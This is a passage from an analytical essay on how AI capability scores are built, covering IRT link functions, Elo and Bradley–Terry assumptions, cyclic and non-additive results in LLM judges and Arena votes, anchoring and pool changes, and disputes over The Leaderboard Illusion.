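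Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved a method for testing the conjoint conditions when measurement error can make observed success rates break them by chance. The method groups test-takers by ability, finds the share of each group that answers each question correctly, and estimates the underlying rates while requiring them to keep the order that the conditions demand. *Measurement Theory*, an online textbook chapter, reports that in simulations the method could distinguish data that followed the Rasch model from data that followed a more complicated one. Domingue then applied it to a reading test whose designers had meant it to have equal intervals.

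The same chapter describes a 2026 study by Degobi and colleagues, which compared three models with increasingly strong assumptions. The first assumes only that people and questions have a common order. The second adds the conjoint conditions but leaves the shape of the curve open, and the third is the Rasch model. The researchers simulated 100 datasets from the Rasch model for each of 45 combinations of test length, sample size and answer format, then used four standard criteria to choose the best model. For some long tests with right-or-wrong answers, three of the criteria shifted towards the order-only model, even though the simulated data had equal intervals.

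In a sample of 500 students answering 45 language questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the order-only model and the Rasch model each did better on two of the four criteria. With all 4,639 students, the order-only model did better on three and the Rasch model on one. If data from a large national exam cannot settle whether its scale has equal intervals, data from a few hundred AI models tested on a few dozen benchmarks are unlikely to.

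### When questions differ in sharpness

The Rasch model requires every question to have the same discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Real questions differ, so most users of IRT give each question its own slope. The log-odds of success then equal the slope multiplied by the difference between ability and difficulty.

Letting the slope differ between questions usually improves the fit, but a point then no longer has a fixed meaning. A one-unit rise in a model's ability multiplies its odds of success by 2.7 on a question with a slope of 1, and by 7.4 on a question with a slope of 2. Lewis compares this to admitting that the questions measure in different units.

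Which of two questions is harder can even depend on the model. Suppose one question has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and another has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 1. A model with an ability of 0 answers the first correctly 50% of the time and the second 12% of the time, while a model with an ability of 3 scores 95% and 98%. The second question is much harder than the first for the weaker model but slightly easier for the stronger one. No scale that simply adds ability and easiness can represent both results.

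Something similar can happen to ratings based on votes. Suppose half the prompts on a site are so easy that voters choose at random between any two models, while the other half separate the models well. On the harder prompts, A beats B with odds of 9 to 1, and B beats C with the same odds. Over all prompts, A therefore beats B 70% of the time, as B does C. The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly for each kind of prompt, so A beats C almost always on the hard prompts and half the time on the easy ones, which comes to 74% overall. Applied to the combined votes, however, the model wrongly predicts that A will beat C about 84% of the time.

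Sharpness also affects the size of every gap. The distances in an Elo rating come from upsets, so if the better model always won, we would have a ranking with no distances. Lewis gives the example of a job applicant who is 10% more productive than a rival. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose the better applicant, while one who can detect only differences of 50% or more will choose almost at random. The gap between the applicants' "job Elo" ratings is much larger with the first employer, though neither applicant has changed. By the same reasoning, if Arena's voters became more careful, its ratings would spread out without any model improving.

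Michell has used a version of this point to attack IRT. If questions were perfectly sharp, so that everyone above a certain ability passed and everyone below it failed, the results would give only the order of abilities, not the intervals between them. It seems odd that better questions should remove the interval scale. Lewis doubts the objection succeeds, because a question with a sharp cutoff yields only a yes or a no, while one with gradually rising success reveals more about where a taker stands. But that defence works only if the variation in a taker's success comes from its ability. If it comes from careless voters or badly worded questions, the rating gaps partly measure noise.

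Ignoring differences in sharpness does little harm for some purposes. Domingue's dissertation of the same title (2012) found that fitting the Rasch model to data that break its assumptions can place low abilities too close together, but that the distortion was small in simulations of how schools and educational programmes use test scores.

A more cautious response, proposed by the Dutch researcher Robert Mokken in 1971, is to stop assuming that the curve has a particular shape. Mokken scaling requires only that the chance of success on each question never falls as ability rises, and that the curves of different questions never cross. Michell points out that the method can therefore put people or questions in order but cannot measure the distances between them. Any relabelling that keeps the order fits equally well, so the result cannot support a forecast.

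### Trends that change with the scale

Unequal steps matter in practice, so AI forecasters can't ignore them. The best evidence for this comes from schools, because education researchers, like forecasters, care about change.

American school systems have judged teachers by how much their students' scores rise. Ballou (2009) explains in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* that this works only if a gain from 15 to 20 points represents as much learning as a gain from 25 to 30. Otherwise, teachers whose students start low are measured on a different scale from those whose students start high, and arbitrary scoring decisions determine who looks better.

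Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, measured how much the choice of scale can affect a result. Earlier research had found that the gap in reading scores between black and white American children was modest when they entered kindergarten and grew quickly afterwards. Bond and Lang tested whether this growth would remain if the scores were rescaled without changing the children's ranking.

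Imagine a test of three skills that children learn in sequence. One black child has no skills and another has two; one white child has one skill and another has two. A year later, each child has learned one more. If we count skills, the gap between the groups is unchanged. But with the same answers, the gap falls from 1.15 standard deviations to zero if the second skill is trivial compared with the other two, and grows from zero to 1.15 if the second skill is the only important one.

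Bond and Lang used two national surveys, each with its own reading test, and searched for the order-preserving scales that made the gap grow the least and the most.

| Survey and scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers' survey, original scale | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Mothers' survey, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Mothers' survey, most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Kindergarten survey, original scale | 0.40 | 0.75 |
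| Kindergarten survey, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Kindergarten survey, most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 |

The gaps are measured in standard deviations. In the survey that followed the children of women from an earlier study, the gap more than doubles on the original scale but nearly disappears on another.

These extreme scales have odd shapes. Those for the mothers' survey are close to staircases, with large jumps between a few levels, and could fairly be called contrived. Bond and Lang therefore also looked for scales that could be justified independently, choosing those on which an early test best predicted a later one. On the mothers' survey, this scale differed only modestly from the original, but the gap shrank slightly, from 0.24 to 0.19, instead of growing. On the kindergarten survey, the gap still grew, by 0.26 instead of 0.35, and all the growth came after first grade.

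Unequal steps can distort comparisons at a single moment, but measures of change are especially vulnerable. Bond and Lang quote the psychologist Thorndike, who warned in 1966 that unequal steps usually do little damage in rough studies of how two variables are related, but much more in studies of changes in scores. A claim that AI progress is accelerating depends even more on equal steps, because it compares two changes. Bond and Lang's exercise would also be less informative about such a claim. They had thousands of children with overlapping scores, which limited how much a new scale could alter the results. A series of yearly leading models, each better than the last, has no such overlap, so the models' order alone does not limit the shape of the upward trend.

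A follow-up paper by Bond and Lang tries to solve this problem by tying test scores to adult outcomes, so that differences in scores stand for differences in something people already know how to measure. The outcomes set the scale's intervals, which fitting curves to the test data alone cannot do.

### Link functions in AI indices

Lewis applies these arguments to AI, mainly to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI computes with IRT from many benchmarks. He argues that the link function alone determines the size of the ECI's intervals. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth one unit of capability and a rise from 27% to 88% worth three. If the curve were a straight line that stopped at 0% and 100%, the larger rise would be worth about 2.7 times the smaller one. Epoch's own paper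 on the method compared these two curves, and they fitted the benchmark data almost equally well. The logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation and the straight line explained 86.8%.

Lewis thinks that swapping one reasonable curve for another would change where individual models fall but leave the overall trend much the same. He is more worried that the calculation uses one shape of curve for every benchmark, adjusting only its position and slope. There is no obvious reason why scores on chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all rise with general capability in the same way.

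The shared curve shape matters because models and benchmarks change together. Suppose AI progress is slowing, while each new benchmark separates models more sharply than the last. Scores on the new benchmarks might then rise as quickly as scores on the old ones did, and progress would look steady. IRT can distinguish this from truly steady progress only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape. Without that assumption, the index becomes a kind of Mokken scale, which orders models but doesn't measure the gaps between them.

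An early version of Epoch's index put GPT-5 perhaps twice as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been of GPT-3, although many people had found the later jump less impressive. Epoch suggested that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump seem smaller, or that data on the oldest models were too sparse. Lewis's explanation is simpler: the sizes of the jumps result from the index's assumptions and need not match anyone's idea of capability. All three explanations fit the facts, and choosing among them would require a measure of capability that does not depend on the index.

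Thermometers once had the same problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so two thermometers that agree at freezing and boiling point can disagree in between, and nothing in either instrument shows which is right. Physicists solved this over many years by improving their theories and instruments together. Lewis allows that AI measurement might develop the same way, but notes that it has no equivalent of freezing and boiling points and no theory of what the scale should measure. A reader of his essay replied that even the kelvin is partly a convention, since cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. But physicists know what equal differences in kelvins are equal amounts of, and when a different scale is useful.

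### Odds as the unit

The strongest defense of Elo-style ratings is that they already have a meaningful unit, the odds of winning. Lewis accepts this and credits the philosopher Toby Ord with persuading him. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, an AI model that gains 100 points multiplies its odds against every opponent by about 1.8. A 100-point lead then means a 64% chance of winning, whether the models are rated near 200 or near 3000. Readers can use these odds without believing that ability is a quantity, and unlike most scores, the ratings make predictions that can turn out to be wrong.

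On this view, a company whose models went from 1300 to 1400 to 1500 made the same gain twice. Each new model would beat its predecessor 64% of the time, which the company could check by having voters compare the two. Claims that progress is accelerating could also be tested. If the next model beat its predecessor 76% of the time, the gain would be larger whether measured in odds or on the normal curve.

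The reply does not make equal gains in odds equally important. Suppose the opponent is a task that stays the same while a model gains 100 points. Depending on where the model started, its success rate rises from 1% to 1.8%, from 50% to 64%, or from 99% to 99.4%. For an attacker who can keep trying until a break-in works, the first gain cuts the average number of attempts from 100 to 57, while the last makes almost no difference. For an operator who needs a system to work every time, the last gain removes more than 40% of the failures, while the first still leaves the system useless.

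## Whether one number can describe a model

A single rating per model can predict unplayed matches only if two assumptions hold. The first, transitivity, means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The second, additivity, is stronger. It means that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. In rating points, the gap between A and C is then the sum of the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C.

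Suppose model A beats model B 64% of the time and B beats model C 64% of the time, so each gap is 100 points. Transitivity requires only that A beat C more than half the time, but additivity requires a gap of 200 points, which is a win rate of 76%. If A actually beats C 57% of the time, a gap of 50 points, the order of the three models is clear, but no set of ratings can reproduce all three results.

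### Results that go in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, each move beats one of the others and loses to the third. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that if one player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, all three would get equal Elo ratings. The ratings give each player a 50% chance of winning every match, although anyone who knows how the three play can predict every result with certainty.

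Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind showed how to split any set of results into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive part gives each player a rating, which is roughly its average advantage over everyone in the pool. The cyclic part is whatever the ratings don't account for. In the example above, A's average advantage, counting zero against itself, is (0 + 100 + 50)/3, or 50 points. B's is 0 and C's is −50.

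| Pair | Actual gap | Gap between ratings | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| B over C | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| A over C | 50 | 100 | −50 |

The last column shows a small rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which A has 50 points over B, B has 50 over C, and C has 50 over A, even though the actual results contain no cycle.

To predict the leftover part, Balduzzi and colleagues give each player two more numbers, *x* and *y*. The predicted log-odds of player 1 beating player 2 are the rating gap plus *x*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>2</sub> − *y*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. If three players have equal ratings and their *x* and *y* values are evenly spaced around a circle, the formula produces rock-paper-scissors.

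The extended rating was tested on eight Go programs, three of which beat each other in a circle. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second version won all its games against a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo rated the wrong program as stronger in two of these three pairings, while the extended rating correctly predicted the favourite in all three. The extended rating uses 24 numbers to describe at most 28 pairings, so a close fit is unsurprising, but the example shows that real AI systems can beat each other in a circle.

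### Wrong order without a circle

Elo can also rank players wrongly when their results are transitive. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes games in which the best player has a small edge over everyone and the second-best has a large edge over the weakest. Suppose player 1 beats both of the others 60% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. If each pair plays 100 games, player 1 wins 120 games and player 2 wins 135. Elo ratings are fitted so that each player's predicted total wins equal their actual total, so player 2 is rated about 39 points above player 1. Elo then predicts that player 2 will beat player 1 56% of the time, although the true figure is 40%.

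Votes on AI answers could follow this pattern if some differences are harder to notice than others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) works through a similar case, in which voters easily see that B is better than C but barely notice that A is better than either. Every majority favours the better answer, but the fitted ratings still put B above A. More votes would not correct the ratings, because the voters' attention causes the error.

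Bertrand and colleagues propose rating each player on both strength and consistency. A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. The log-odds of a win are the difference in strength multiplied by both players' consistency, so the same difference can produce a close match or a lopsided one. When the researchers applied this method only to pairs of elite online chess players who had met more than 80 times, the results fitted a single order. Results from StarCraft, a strategy video game, seemed to fit a single order less well, even for pairs with more than 200 games.

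### AI judges and human voters

Many evaluators now have a language model compare answers in place of people. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether such judges are transitive. They used the instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each model's answers with those of one baseline model. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, verdicts on three models were circular (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) for 4% of instructions when the models were far apart in ability, and for 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23% regardless of the gap in ability.

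The circles arose partly because the judges favoured answers in a particular position. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, this affected more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some circles on instructions where position made no difference, perhaps because it weighed different qualities in different comparisons.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, the 20 models no longer beat each other in circles, but the rating gaps between them still did not quite add up. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the contestants, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should have done the same, but it beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, a gap 33 Elo points larger. Such errors matter when a ranking depends on a single baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only a fifth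 of the models kept the same rank. They recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the results.

Both judges date from 2023, and newer ones may be more consistent. However, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found inconsistency in every language model it tested. It tested for strong transitivity, a condition stricter than transitivity but weaker than additivity. Under this condition, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The models' own preferences broke this rule more often than random variation around any single ordering could explain, even with controls for prompt wording and option order.

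Human votes also depart slightly from what a single rating per model would predict. In an early set of Arena votes, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model selected for the analysis, but that the full results did not form a consistent order. Chance alone can cause this when some pairs have few votes, so Xing compared the inconsistency with what chance would produce. In 15,001 Arena votes on 32 models, the cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total variation in log-odds (measured by their squares). In votes simulated from the Bradley–Terry model, it averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% only one time in twenty. The cycles in the real votes are therefore probably not due to chance alone, but they account for very little of the variation.

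In a larger analysis, *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and found a more regular error. Additivity held almost exactly for models from different companies but failed for related models. Based on their results against other models, Llama 3 70B should have beaten the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of the votes that were not ties. It won 64.7% of 7,797 such votes, which corresponds to a gap of 105 Elo points instead of the predicted 73.

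Votes between two versions of the same model were more one-sided than the Bradley–Terry model predicts from their ratings, as if the rating gap were 37% larger. The figure was 26% for different sizes of one generation and 12% for other models from the same company. A likely reason is that close relatives share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters judge them on the few details that differ, and the better model wins more consistently. Unrelated models differ in many ways, so the choice between them depends more on taste.

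A 100-point gap can therefore mean a 64% win rate between two companies' models and about 69% between two versions of one model. A company makes the second comparison when it measures how much a new version has improved. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 votes directly comparing the two versions are enough to measure that win rate to within three percentage points, while votes against other opponents leave an error of 2.5 points however many the company collects. Correcting for relatedness between models hardly changes the ranking. It moved no model by more than 8 Elo points, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models.

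### Why Elo still predicts well

Ratings can be useful even if their assumptions are false. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on real results from Arena votes and seven games, including chess, tennis and Go. After fitting the model, they added information that should be useless if the model is correct, such as ratings computed from a separate half of the data. This improved the fit by more than chance would explain in all eight datasets, so they rejected the model for each one.

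They then tested how well several rating systems predicted each result from the earlier ones. One system gave each player several numbers, so it could represent circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Another kept a separate win rate for every pair. Elo or one of its close relatives, which also give each player a single main rating, predicted best in seven of the eight datasets. The exception was the dataset for the card game Hearthstone, where the "players" were types of deck.

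Tang and colleagues attribute this mainly to sparse data. The chess data covered 185,000 people, who had played about 125 games each, so most pairs had never played each other. A system with many numbers per player needs many games to estimate them, and with too few it partly fits chance results. In simulations with more games per player, the complex systems often overtook Elo when the true win rates did not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

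Sparse data cannot explain the Arena result, since each model had about 23,000 votes on average. The researchers scored predictions by log loss, a penalty that grows when a system gives a low probability to what happens. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.693. Elo scored 0.6607 and the system with several numbers per model scored 0.6611, so the extra numbers did not improve predictions. Similarly, Bakshi and colleagues found that rating systems that allow circles improved predictions of new votes by at most about 0.02%.

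With more than a million votes, a statistical test can detect departures from the Bradley–Terry model too small to affect most predictions. One number per model predicts the next vote on Arena nearly as well as anything more complicated. But Elo's prediction error is not far below that of pure guessing, because individual votes are hard to predict. A large difference between models on a rare kind of prompt would barely change this error, so good predictions overall do not show that models have the same strengths.

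Tang and colleagues also warn that Elo can rank players in the wrong order because of who plays whom. In their constructed example, player 2 would beat player 3 60% of the time, but the two never meet. Player 3 plays only the weakest player and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 faces only one weaker opponent, which is slightly better than the weakest player, and beats it 70% of the time. Elo puts player 3 about 640 points above player 2. After 10,000 simulated games, the confidence intervals of the two ratings were far apart, so a reader could not tell from them that the order was wrong.

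### Different ratings for different tasks

Arena publishes separate rankings for categories such as coding and creative writing, and a model can do better in one than in another. Its overall rating therefore depends on what users ask. Suppose model A beats model B 70% of the time on coding prompts and 40% of the time on creative writing. If 20% of the prompts are for coding and the rest are for creative writing, A wins 46% of all votes and ranks below B. If 60% are for coding, A wins 58% and ranks above B.

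Mixing categories can create a circle. Suppose the order is A, B, C in coding, B, C, A in writing, and C, A, B in mathematics, and voters always choose the better model. If each category supplies a third of the prompts, A beats B two thirds of the time, B beats C two thirds of the time, and C beats A two thirds of the time. Each category is transitive, but the overall ratings are equal, so they don't help predict which model will win. Xing notes that pooling votes across categories might explain the circles in the Arena data.

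Models appear to have lasting strengths in particular subjects. Bakshi and colleagues sorted the prompts in a 2025 release of Arena votes into 20 topics and found where each model did better or worse than its rating implied. Versions of the same model tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same topics. The correlation between them was 0.34 higher than between unrelated models, which would be unlikely if the differences between topics were only luck.

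### One component across many benchmarks

The best evidence that one number can describe a model comes from testing models on tasks. Researchers collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores, called the first principal component, that captures the most variation between models. If models that do well on one benchmark do well on all of them, this component captures most of the variation.

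*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) made the idea influential. It found that the first component explained about 80% of the variance. Newer estimates are similar. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first component explained 79.4% for a snapshot of frontier models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method, factor analysis, on 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and found that one factor explained 75%.

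The share of variance that one number captures depends on the method and the data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that factor analysis estimates errors specific to one benchmark separately. Principal component analysis does not, so its components can absorb some of those errors. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured only about half the variance in a broad set of benchmarks. Many scores in that set were missing, and Epoch filled them in from similar models.

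Testing a wide range of models can also make benchmark scores rise together, just as spelling and sprinting scores would among children aged 5 to 15, because older children do better at both. Epoch AI makes the same point about its own data, in which the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Release dates probably don't explain all of the correlation, though, since the snapshot of frontier models also had one dominant component.

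Epoch also found a weaker second component, on the border of statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks that involve operating a computer or working through many steps, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness".

Epoch AI calls the two possible explanations for the general component "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single ability drives performance on every task, so a developer can only improve a model at everything at once. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for each improvement. Both would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic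 invested heavily in programming agents but its models did not become equally exceptional at mathematics.

The difference matters for safety because in the contingent case a developer could greatly improve one dangerous skill without improving the rest. A strong general component in today's data would not rule this out, because the data come from models that companies have chosen to build, most of which they sell for general use.

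### How an average hides a specialist

Suppose an index rates models on ten skills, one of which is attacking computer networks, and averages the ten ratings.

| Model | Each of nine other skills | Attacking networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1400 | 1400 | 1400 |
| Specialist | 1360 | 1760 | 1400 |
| Stronger generalist | 1510 | 1510 | 1510 |

The specialist has the same average as the old model, but it is 360 points better at attacks, which multiplies its odds of success by about 8. If the old model completed a certain attack 10% of the time, the specialist would complete it 47% of the time. A safety threshold at an average of 1500 would apply to the generalist but not to the specialist, even though the specialist is 250 points better at attacks.

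Ratings based on votes can hide a large difference in one skill. If 1% of prompts concern network attacks and two models are otherwise equal, a model that wins every vote on those prompts raises its overall win rate from 50% to 50.5%. That is a lead of about 3.5 Elo points, far less than the uncertainty in a rating based on 1,000 votes.

More sophisticated averaging may not solve the problem. The ECI gives more weight to benchmarks that are more informative about general capability, so benchmarks that rank models in an unusual order tend to count for less, even though a specialised model would produce such an order. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores "despite being very capable within their domain".

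Abilities have usually risen together, so a high general rating is still a reason to test a model for dangerous skills, though a low rating is a poor reason to skip the tests. To detect the specialist in the table, evaluators would have to measure network attacks separately and set a threshold on that score, or report separate scores for several abilities instead of an average.

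## What happens to ratings when the pool of models changes

Arena's pool of models changes often. In October 2026, Arena added models to its text ranking on five days, while older models stopped receiving votes. Anyone who compares this year's leader at 1500 with last year's at 1400 assumes that these changes don't affect the rating scale.

If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, adding a model to the pool would not change the rating gap between two others, apart from noise. Suppose A and B have strengths of 3 and 1, so A beats B 75% of the time. A newcomer, C, also has a strength of 3, so it beats A half the time and B 75% of the time. Strengths of 3, 1 and 3 reproduce all three results, and the gap between A and B stays at 191 points. The results against C usually reduce the noise, because they are indirect evidence about A and B. This is why Arena keeps the votes on retired models in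 its calculation.

### A newcomer that moves the others

Suppose that A and B tie, C beats B 80% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. No set of ratings fits these results, since two models with equal ratings should do equally well against C. Before C joins the pool, A and B have equal ratings. If every pair then plays 100 matches, A wins 110 in total, B wins 70 and C wins 120. The fitted ratings have to match those totals, so C gets the highest rating.

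| Pair | Actual win rate | Fitted gap | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 96 | 63% |
| C over B | 80% | 120 | 67% |
| C over A | 40% | 24 | 53% |

Adding C to the pool has put A 96 points above B, although neither model has changed and they still tie when compared directly. It has also put C above A, even though A beats C.

C's rating depends on which models are in the pool when it arrives, even if all the win rates stay the same. If B had left the pool before then, C would have played only A, and its rating would be 70 points below A's. If A had left instead, C would have played only B, and its rating would be 241 points above both.

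Arena's votes fit the equation much better than these invented results, where every prediction is wrong by 13 percentage points. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected real Arena ratings for the effect of relatedness between models, no rating moved by more than 8 points. Over several years, however, small errors could add up. Voters mostly compare new models with recent ones, so the gap between a 2023 model and a 2026 model depends on a chain of comparisons. If the gap at each of ten steps were 10 points too wide, the total gap would be 100 points too wide.

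### What an anchor holds still

Adding the same number to every rating changes no prediction, so the ratings have no unique values without a further constraint. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a general problem of paired-comparison models. One simple constraint is to fix the pool's average at a number such as 1500, but then adding a weak model raises the other models' ratings. If four models average 1500 and a fifth joins 300 points below that average, recentring adds 60 points to each of the original four.

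Arena avoids this by fixing the score of its anchor, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published in July 2025 under the site's former name, this makes scores comparable across periods. That is true only if Mixtral performs equally well under each period's conditions. If users start asking harder questions and Mixtral does 30 points worse against every other model, its score stays at 1,114 and all the others rise by 30.

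A model that its developer can update is an even riskier anchor. The two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on Arena scored 1201 and 1152 in 2023. If Arena had anchored its scale on "GPT-4" at 1201 and not noticed a switch from the first version to the second, every other model would have gained 49 points. Mixtral is a safer anchor because its weights are public and a saved copy does not change. But the company running a model can still affect its answers, which is why Arena has listed copies of one image model separately when different companies hosted them.

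After the anchor model is retired, its old votes still count in the calculation. But new models are no longer compared with it directly, so their estimated distance from it depends on the models in between. If nine links in a chain each had an independent error of 5 points, the typical error over the whole chain would be 15 points. Arena has many overlapping chains, which reduces this kind of error but not errors that all go in the same direction.

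Using a single anchor also sets the scale's position but doesn't fix the gaps between ratings. If voters became more careful and all gaps grew by 10%, Mixtral, the anchor, would stay at 1,114, while a model at 1,514 would rise to 1,554.

### Changes of method

Arena can also change its ratings by changing the calculation. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS tried to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. It added terms for answer length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry equation, so that a win due to a longer or better-formatted answer would no longer count fully towards the model's strength. This changed the ranking, and the adjusted scores are now the default on the text leaderboard. They measure something different from the original scores because they predict how people would vote if both answers had the same style.

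Rating gaps also depend on how ties are counted. Suppose voters prefer A 40% of the time, prefer B 20% of the time, and otherwise call a tie. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a win rate of 60%, or a lead of 70 points. Davidson's 1970 model, one of those that Ameli and colleagues build on, treats a tie as a separate outcome, so the gap depends on the ratio of wins to losses and A leads by 120 points. The votes from ordinary chats that Arena began to count in May 2026 contain no ties, because Arena discards the comparisons that users skip. Adding these votes has probably widened some gaps slightly.

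In 2025, a new design for LMArena's website changed how models were tested, which shifted the scores of models that had not themselves changed. From 27 May, users could vote, ask a follow-up question and vote again on a new pair of models, both of which received the winning answer from the previous round as context. About 30% of votes in the new data came from these later rounds. LMArena found that including them lowered the scores of all Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini models did better in later rounds when the earlier answers had also come from Gemini models.

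Arena has also changed which votes it counts. In July 2025 it strengthened two existing filters. One limits how often the most common prompts can appear and removes about 10% of votes, and the other removes conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to. Two months later it started filtering out users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Each change may well have improved the ratings, but a series of scores copied from the site over three years combines several methods. To separate progress from changes in method, someone would have to recalculate the whole series from the original votes using a single method. Forecasts stated in Arena points also need to account for these changes.

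### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) is the most detailed criticism of how Arena manages its pool of models. It combines records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

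Singh and colleagues were particularly concerned about private testing, in which a company could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see their scores, and publish only the score of the version it chose to release. To find these versions, they collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. They attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and another 16 to Meta on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them.

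Models also appeared at very different rates. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily figure for a model from Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. Extra battles narrow a model's confidence interval and give its developer more user prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data.

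Older models disappeared from Arena, often without notice. Its code listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of 243 had almost stopped appearing in battles, including 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones.

Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths depended on the kind of prompt to show why retirement matters. Model B, for example, beat model D 90% of the time on one kind and 20% on the other. The first 1,000 battles used mostly the first kind of prompt, and the next 1,000 moved towards the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the ranking, because D's record came almost entirely from the first kind. Real prompts have also shifted, with Russian ones growing from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. But the researchers chose the simulated win rates to make the problem visible, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how far retirements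 have moved Arena's actual ratings.

Singh and colleagues also warned that retirements could split the pool into groups with no matches between them, so that ratings could not be compared across groups. They showed this in a simulation but did not show that it had happened on Arena, where old votes continue to link the models.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of these points. LMArena said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that larger companies had more versions because they developed more models. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI, and that it showed the best models more often to improve the experience for users. None of this contradicts the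 finding that some companies tested many more versions than others.

Part of the dispute was about definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and said the correct share was 40.9%. The 8.8% figure counts only models whose developers release everything, including training data and code. Singh and colleagues reported models with public weights separately, at 29.7%. Their two figures add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

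The two sides also disagreed about an experiment in which Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples drawn from Arena battles. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B. The rise from the first to the last equals about 200 Elo points. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the version with the most Arena data scored slightly lower than the version with none. LMArena replied that an AI judge had chosen the winners on ArenaHard, so the experiment could not establish the gain on Arena itself. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but the experiment still shows that training on one kind of prompt can greatly improve results on that kind without improving results on a broader test.

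### The best of 27

Choosing the highest of several scores biases the result upward, even if every version is equally good. A score has about a 2.3% chance of landing more than two standard errors above its true value. With 27 independent scores, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.977<sup>27</sup>, or nearly half. On average, the highest of the 27 is about 2.0 standard errors too high. The average excess is 0.6 standard errors for the better of two versions, 1.5 for the best of ten, and 2.2 for the best of fifty.

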